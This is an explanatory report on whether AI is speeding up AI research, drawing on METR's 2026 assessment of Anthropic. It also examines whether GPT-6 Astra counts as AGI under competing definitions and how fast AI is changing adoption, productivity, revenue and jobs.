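If AI made 90% of the work instant, the whole would go ten times as fast, the same limit as before. If AI did that 90% only ten times as fast, the whole would speed up by a factor of 5.3. In AI research, the part that stays slow is most likely to be experiments, since designing a training run faster doesn't shorten the three weeks it may need on the available chips.

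The formula assumes that people go on doing research in the same way. But a company with plenty of research labour and few chips could put more thought into choosing each experiment, or run smaller experiments and analyse them better. In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing, using data on what four AI companies had spent on each. One version of their analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, meaning that the companies could easily replace computing with labour. When they allowed for the fact that experiments on the newest models keep getting more expensive, the figure fell to about zero, meaning that the companies could hardly replace it at all. An explosion driven by software alone looks plausible if the first figure is right and very unlikely if the second is.

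Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this plausibly means researchers were getting more than twice as much done. One of his readers pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of it, then making code instant would at most double both their research and their code. An eightfold increase therefore counts against a strict bottleneck of this kind, unless much of the new code isn't worth having. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

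### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct outside evidence on how strong the loop is. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

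The main result, that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, relies on models the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models rule that out. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

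METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the benchmark figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

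METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's pace of progress rose by 90%, so AI would account for 72 percentage points of the rise and other causes for 18. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI would be multiplying that pace by about 1.6. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

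Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, those with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They could still be compatible with METR's main finding, because under the bottleneck formula a 12-fold speed-up on half of the work makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast.

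There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already complained that the company's staff survey was too small and badly framed to support its conclusions. A stronger reason is METR's own experiment from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. METR began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it stopped giving reliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse. So we can infer little from the old result about the models of late 2026, and nobody has a good replacement for it.

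### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, openness has a real drawback, although secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interest.

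The redactions most weaken the part of the report that bears on a runaway. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would hold back further progress over the next 12 months, and it inferred a substantial risk that the acceleration would increase. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the claim about them, though they can roughly compare the 1.9 with public benchmark scores. METR also admits that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its present view.

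In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

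The result surprised people who follow the subject. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's result merely reflects what it expected to find.

### More inputs or better AI

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain the acceleration differently. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out one input, the scaling of training compute, but spending also pays for experiments, data and researchers. METR looked at several of these too, but it had to divide the credit between them and AI by judgement, and its 80% is a guess. Choosing between the two accounts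 requires the figures that Anthropic redacted.

Their explanation requires a lot, however, because in the model above, progress becomes permanently twice as fast only if cumulative effort grows at twice its old rate. A company whose cumulative effort used to double every year would now have to double it every six months. METR similarly said that diminishing returns would make a large acceleration surprising unless some other input had grown remarkably.

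The same condition applies to AI. Suppose again that cumulative effort doubles every year, and that a new model makes all of a company's researchers twice as productive. Progress immediately doubles in speed, but it slows to 1.33 times its old pace after a year and 1.14 times after two, because the extra effort also enlarges the total that has to keep doubling. The speed-up lasts only if productivity keeps rising. One year at about double speed could therefore come from either a single large gain in productivity or a loop that is getting stronger. If Anthropic were still progressing at twice its old pace in 2028, a single gain would be a poor explanation.

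Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. Few people would attribute that speedup to AI doing AI research. It shows that one new method can almost double the pace, so a similar increase isn't enough to show a feedback loop. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the earlier acceleration doesn't explain its result, but Anthropic may have adopted the new methods later than its rivals. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and METR lists reasons why the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

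If AI had greatly accelerated research, there should be evidence of faster discovery beyond the companies' own benchmarks. In an August 2026 study for METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for it in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can repeat their analysis, but public records would miss algorithms that companies keep secret, and in AI research those are the discoveries that matter most.

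In September 2026 Naam estimated that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to cause an explosion. In the earlier example, each improvement leads to *k* more, and an explosion needs *k* to be above 1. Naam's estimate would put *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11 to 25% to progress. METR's figures, published two months later, suggest that AI adds about 60%, which corresponds to a *k* of almost 0.4. This comparison is rough, and *k* would be higher if the later rounds of improvement haven't arrived yet. But if METR is even approximately right, the loop is stronger than Naam thought and still well short of running away on its own.

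### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In November, Naam turned to how well AI does the work itself. OpenAI had published its agents' monthly success rates on real research tasks from January to July, and later extended the series to October. Google DeepMind released similar data for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam used these data to calculate the 80% horizons mentioned earlier, which were 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trend implies about 9 hours for OpenAI and about 6 hours for Google.

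Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI measures its tasks in an expert's time, this alone could reduce OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. Naam notes that "AI 2027" expected this difference, but he treats his figures as evidence of something larger. The benchmark figures are also less reliable for long tasks. In the January version of its test set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

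The rate of improvement matters more to a feedback loop than the present gap, and OpenAI's data show faster improvement than Naam's summary suggests. The 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October, but the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. If those tasks take three hours on average, and success falls with length as in the formula for time horizons with *b* equal to 1, the 50% horizon rose from about 0.9 to 2.6 hours, doubling about every four and a half months. That is close to the benchmark trend.

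Both measures can be right. A system that completes nearly half of its three-hour tasks but fails one in five of its 15-minute tasks is capable but unreliable. Naam therefore has good reason to say that nobody can leave such a system to run research alone, but his evidence doesn't show that its ability has stopped growing.

OpenAI's figures have their own weakness, since its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As the agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks suit the agents and stop assigning the others, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, and it aims to have an AI system that can advance deep learning on its own by March 2028. Anthropic employees likewise told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, though METR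 saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Judgement

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Judgement is still the models' weak point. They failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of test and said the results didn't surprise him.

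The cause of this weakness is fairly clear. Companies train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is much harder when nobody can define success, or when the result takes months to arrive, as when someone chooses a new direction for research. This is why, in METR's November results, models are improving fastest at work that companies know how to reward.

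People who expect an explosion can answer that AI doesn't need good judgement if it can test many ideas quickly and keep the ones that work. This is a strong reply for small improvements, such as a faster program, because each trial takes little time or computing power. For a new way of training large models, one trial can take weeks and a large share of a company's chips, so choosing badly wastes a lot of both.

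If choosing what to work on and interpreting the results make up a fifth of AI research, and people keep doing that fifth at their usual speed, then by the bottleneck formula research can go at most five times as fast, however good AI becomes at everything else. That would still be extraordinary, but the 50-fold acceleration of research in "AI 2027" would require AI to take over at least 98% of the work.

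## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether arrival would be an event

AI does not yet do 98% of AI research, but in September 2026 several people in the industry announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with the words quoted in the headline of Axios' report, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

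Brockman was giving a personal opinion. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's documents on Astra don't formally declare AGI. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X that weekend that "AGI has arrived". He runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had made this claim before, and according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*, he had recently dismissed the term "AGI" as effectively meaningless.

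Monroe attributes a similar claim to Sam Altman, but Altman's own words were more guarded. Axios (2026) reports that at a preview he said he expected Astra to invent new things in a way that mattered, and called this "a very AGI-like thing". In the same few days he called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he says Astra meets only one or two of his ten requirements for AGI. But a forum post by gleem, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying that the model looked like a genuine advance.

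### What ARC Prize measured

The best outside evidence came from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs François Chollet's ARC tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The score is not simply the share of games won. ARC Prize compares how many actions people and the AI system need on each level, roughly like this:

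level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a cap

If people typically need 20 actions and the AI system needs 40, it gets 25% for that level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the state of the game, passes its move back, and controls what it can remember between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that they fit within the model's input limit.

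The two figures are compatible because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests Astra with the memory that OpenAI built for it. Memory mattered more here than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points more than Astra scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

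In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, an eightfold improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which TNW explains mixes results from two different harnesses.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that the higher score relied on software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason to prefer 62.7% when comparing companies. The higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since ARC Prize's human participants also remembered what they had just been thinking, but ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

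At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful participant on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and it acknowledges that this is no longer true of frontier models. This measure of efficiency counts actions and leaves out cost. Participants cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the $18,817 that ARC Prize spent on the 99.9% run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

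### Three tests of one system

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to measuring this, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval result in the launch materials. That omission proves little, since GDPval covers only one-off tasks. Epoch AI's trial on its own work is more informative, because even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee.

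The charter's definition also depends on which work counts as economically valuable. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age, an Australian magazine, that deciding this involves a value judgement. Suppose that physical jobs AI can't do account for 40% of the value of all work. To outperform people at half of all work, AI would have to outperform them at 50/60, or 83%, of the rest. If only work at a computer counted, 50% of that work would be enough, so the same system could meet one version of the definition but not the other.

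*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and others, defines AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It proposes a test covering ten areas of ability, taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence and worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and still know it weeks later.

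A newer model could do much better and still have this gap. With full marks in nine areas and zero for long-term memory, it would total 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would be zero. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that a high total can hide a kind of amnesia, and that developers can partly disguise it by keeping more text in the model's context window. Condensing a long conversation, as the Provider Adapter does, looks like a similar workaround. It is enough for a game of a few hundred moves, but probably not for a job that a person learns over a year.

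ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has learned one family of games that efficiently, which is impressive but far short of the definition.

| Test | What AGI has to do | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and trials on real work suggest not |
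| Psychometric (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Match a well-educated adult in all ten areas | No, unless it can store long-term memories |
| Skill acquisition (ARC Prize) | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Passed on ARC-AGI-3, unknown in general |

The verdicts differ because a machine can have one ability without having others that usually accompany it in people. Someone who can do research-level mathematics can almost always learn the routines of a new office, so an employer can infer the second ability from the first, but nobody can safely make that inference about Astra.

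### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Brockman had expected AGI to come in one big moment, but he told Fortune (2026) that it had come in bits and pieces. He later wrote that people could date the AGI era from "this model, the last one, or the next one".

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that there is no identifiable moment when AGI arrives. They reasoned that AI has its effects through deployment, so crossing a capability threshold changes little immediately. They contrasted this with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and whose use had immediate effects. If AGI is instead defined by its economic effects, nobody can recognise it until years after its release. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI, and firms and governments carried on much as before.

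Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 whatever progress OpenAI made. *Tech Trenches* finds it suspicious that OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era 129 days later. The new agreement made the claim easier to make, since no panel had to confirm it, but it also removed a financial motive for declaring AGI early.

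Some thresholds bring sudden effects. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful hacking abilities because the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. AI research may have a similar threshold, where a small gain in ability could have an enormous effect because people would no longer have to do any of the work and so would no longer slow it down.

But both examples concern particular abilities, and calling a system AGI wouldn't tell anyone whether it had them. A model could be expert at breaking into computers and still fail all three tests of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that AGI isn't a useful milestone, though thresholds for particular abilities might be.

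### If human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work on philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires competence across many fields. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either, or a mind that works like ours, because an intelligent alien might not have one. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, and Chen and his colleagues ask us to judge machines the same way. Their evidence includes an experiment in which judges chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5, and took the model for the human 73% of the time.

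These systems can't learn a job over months as a person can, which is an objection to calling them generally intelligent. But people can also lose much of their ability to form memories without losing their intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any new long-term memories of facts or events, yet his IQ remained above average. Nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence, though he couldn't have done most jobs that involve learning along the way. His case supports Chen and his colleagues' view of intelligence. It also shows how a system could have general intelligence and still be unable to replace most workers.

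This view helps enthusiasts answer critics who say that machines can't be generally intelligent or that the idea is meaningless, but it is much less helpful to those who expect AGI to transform the world. If AGI had arrived by February 2026, it came without any visible break with the past. Altman made much the same point in an interview quoted by Windows Central, where he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far.

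An enthusiast can answer that the break will come later, when AI can do research without people. That position is coherent, but it requires a far more capable system than the one Chen and his colleagues describe. Using their low threshold to show that AGI has arrived, and then a high one to predict what it will do, would be a mistake. Sceptics can't conclude from the quiet arrival that AGI will change little, because electricity also arrived quietly and still transformed factories.

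### Who moved the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics raise the standard for AGI whenever AI meets it. The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had helped write the psychometric definition, but he judged Astra by ten requirements from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence.

Marcus made that bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024, before the psychometric definition came out. So he set his standard long before he saw Astra. But his list includes Pulitzer-worthy books and Nobel-worthy discoveries, which hardly any human could produce. Forrester is right that this is too high a bar for human-level AI.

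Chollet looks like a clearer case, since he and his colleagues have replaced each ARC test with a harder one. When o3 did very well on the first test in December 2024, he said that it wasn't AGI because it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks, according to Fortune (2024). But he also said at the time that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and each new ARC test applies this rule. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a similar rule to Astra, telling *Information Age* that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The weakness of such rules is that one odd failure could disqualify a system that does almost everything else better than people.

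Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that enthusiasts lower the standard until something meets it. Altman's statements fit this quite well. OpenAI once wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity", but the journalist Alex Heath reports that in December 2024 Altman expected it to "matter much less" than people thought. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts that he later told *Forbes* OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement".

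People can have good reasons to change a standard. Many once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Declaring success without applying any standard is harder to defend. In 2024 Huang predicted that AI would pass human tests within five years, provided someone first specified the tests. In 2026 he announced that AGI had arrived, without specifying any tests. OpenAI's charter still has its old definition of AGI, but Brockman didn't show that Astra met it.

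## Whether the economy is changing faster than in earlier transitions

Whatever people decide to call Astra, a technology that transforms the economy must eventually change what firms produce and whom they employ. Williams notes that people who expect superintelligence soon also expect growth without historical precedent, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think society will take decades to adapt. The two views imply roughly the following:

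| | A break within years | A normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Firms soon hand whole jobs to AI | Many people try AI quickly, but deep use takes decades |
| Output | Growth far above any on record, perhaps 20% a year | Growth perhaps a percentage point higher |
| Jobs | Employment or pay collapses in whole occupations | Work shifts gradually within and between jobs |
| Asset prices | Very high real interest rates | Ordinary interest rates, perhaps a boom and bust in shares |

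Both views are consistent with modest effects until AI can do most work unaided. The figures for 2026 are therefore strong evidence against predictions of a transformed economy by now, but only weak evidence against predictions of one in 2029.

### Users and hours

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three. By May 2026 the figure for generative AI was 62%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users worldwide in February 2026, according to AI Frontier, a website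 that collects such figures.

The comparison with earlier technologies comes from surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who count from each technology's first mass-market product. AI's lead is less clear at work. In their working paper, they found that AI had spread through workplaces only as fast as the personal computer, but in the published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they found that it had spread faster. The Decoder points out that computers and internet connections also cost more and needed more infrastructure. Anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, so AI spread faster partly because computers and the internet were already widespread.

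Firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any of their functions. The share saying yes rose from about 18% in mid-December 2025 to 22% in early August 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If this share follows a logistic curve that ends with every firm using AI, it will pass 50% around the end of 2028 and 80% in autumn 2031. Firms have predicted their own adoption well. Around the start of 2026 they expected 22% to be using AI within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the share in the July surveys was just under that.

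Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the bureau has changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording. Since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, and the first result was slightly lower.

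Other surveys give very different figures because they count different things. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, only 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. Around the start of 2026, the census figure was 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms were using AI.

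None of these figures measures how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts an email with AI or AI runs the whole accounts department. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI assists between 1% and 7% of all American working hours, and that the time users report saving comes to 1.4% of all hours. If people spent the saved time on equally useful work, output would rise by about 1.4%. In a Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of small businesses used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

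David's figures for electrification measured how heavily factories used electric motors, whose share of factory power took more than twenty years to rise from under 5% to half. The comparable figure for AI is its share of working hours, which is still within a few percentage points of the electric motor's share of factory power in 1899. AI's share could rise much faster, but the number of people who have tried AI doesn't show that it will.

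### More code, but not much more output

In software, where people use AI most heavily, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. He and co-authors found that pull requests, the changes programmers submit for review, doubled at one firm. Narayanan's estimate that writing code is about a third of a programmer's work fits the gap between code and releases. If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives

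1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/2.8) ≈ 1.27

or 27% more finished software. The close match may be partly luck, because more code isn't the same as faster coding. The missing downloads are harder to explain away, since software that nobody uses adds little to the economy.

Large companies show a similar gap. In August 2026 McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37%. AI could be useful without raising profits, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, but the gains should then appear in national productivity.

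American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is an annualised rate, and productivity rose by about 0.9% in the quarter itself. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since late 2019. All these rates are far below the growth of 20% a year that Nordhaus used to define a singularity.

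Output grew at an annualised 3.4% in the third quarter, and PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026) credits AI with a real boom. It cites the economist Skanda Amarnath's estimate that the kinds of spending most closely tied to AI total well over 7.5% of GDP. However, building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, whether or not anyone later gets useful work out of it, so the boom is evidence of what investors expect from AI rather than of gains to its users.

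Forecasts of those gains vary enormously. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could do about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of each by roughly 15%. Multiplying these gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

as the total gain in productivity over the decade. In November 2025 Anthropic used a sample of conversations with Claude to estimate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points *a year*. That is about 25 times as much, but it relies on Claude's own estimates of the time it saves and leaves out the time people spend checking its answers.

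The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues fall between the two. Nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three. That is about twice the gain Acemoglu forecast over ten years, though he measured productivity differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. His forecast now looks too low, mainly because AI can do far more than it could in 2024. Yet even the executives' forecast would add less than half a percentage point a year to growth, as one would expect of a normal technology.

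### What customers pay

AI companies' sales are growing at a rate that hardly any earlier technology matched. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. The census share of firms using AI rose by less than half over a similar period, so firms that already used AI were increasing their use much faster than other firms were adopting it.

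Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculated in the spring that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He wondered whether Anthropic, after overtaking OpenAI, would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's threefold or fourfold. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters, but only 1.47-fold between the second and third. That pace would amount to 4.6-fold growth in a year, so Anthropic has moved most of the way towards OpenAI's rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it also returned to an operating loss.

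Even slower growth of this kind can't go unnoticed for long. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, or roughly 0.2% of American GDP. Two more years of 4.6-fold annual growth would take it to more than 4%. Customers would keep spending that much only if AI did a great deal of work for them. If revenue keeps growing at this rate until late 2028 and productivity still hasn't risen, people who expect a break with the past will have much more to explain than they do now.

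### Jobs for beginners

American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and unemployment fell to 4.1%. That rules out mass unemployment caused by AI so far, but a small group can lose many jobs with little effect on the national figures. In August Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If this group would normally make up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall would lower total employment by about 0.4%. The finding is consistent with the title of their update, which begins "No Widespread Displacement".

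Whether AI caused the shortfall is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. PJ Media points to higher minimum wages and to low staff turnover, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers. Minimum wages are an unlikely cause in well-paid fields such as software. Remote work is a more likely one, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. The original Stanford study compared occupations within the same firm, which controls for shocks that hit a whole firm equally but can't rule out a change that affected only junior office jobs.

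Studies of existing staff mostly find no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than about 1%. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues likewise reported no effect on employment. These results are consistent with the Stanford finding, because a firm can stop recruiting while keeping all its staff. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. If that pattern is general, young people would feel the effects years before unemployment rose. The changes people expect are also small, with the executives predicting that AI will cut employment by 0.7% over three years and employees predicting that it will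 raise employment by 0.5%.

### What interest rates imply

Unlike statistics, which describe the past, market indicators reflect what investors with money at stake expect. The essayist Richard Hanania has written that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer these indicators, while those who expect utopia or doom listen to people in the industry. The division is less neat than that, because the critic he was answering had cited measured trends such as METR's, and Todd, who expects fast progress, relies on revenue and the price of computing.

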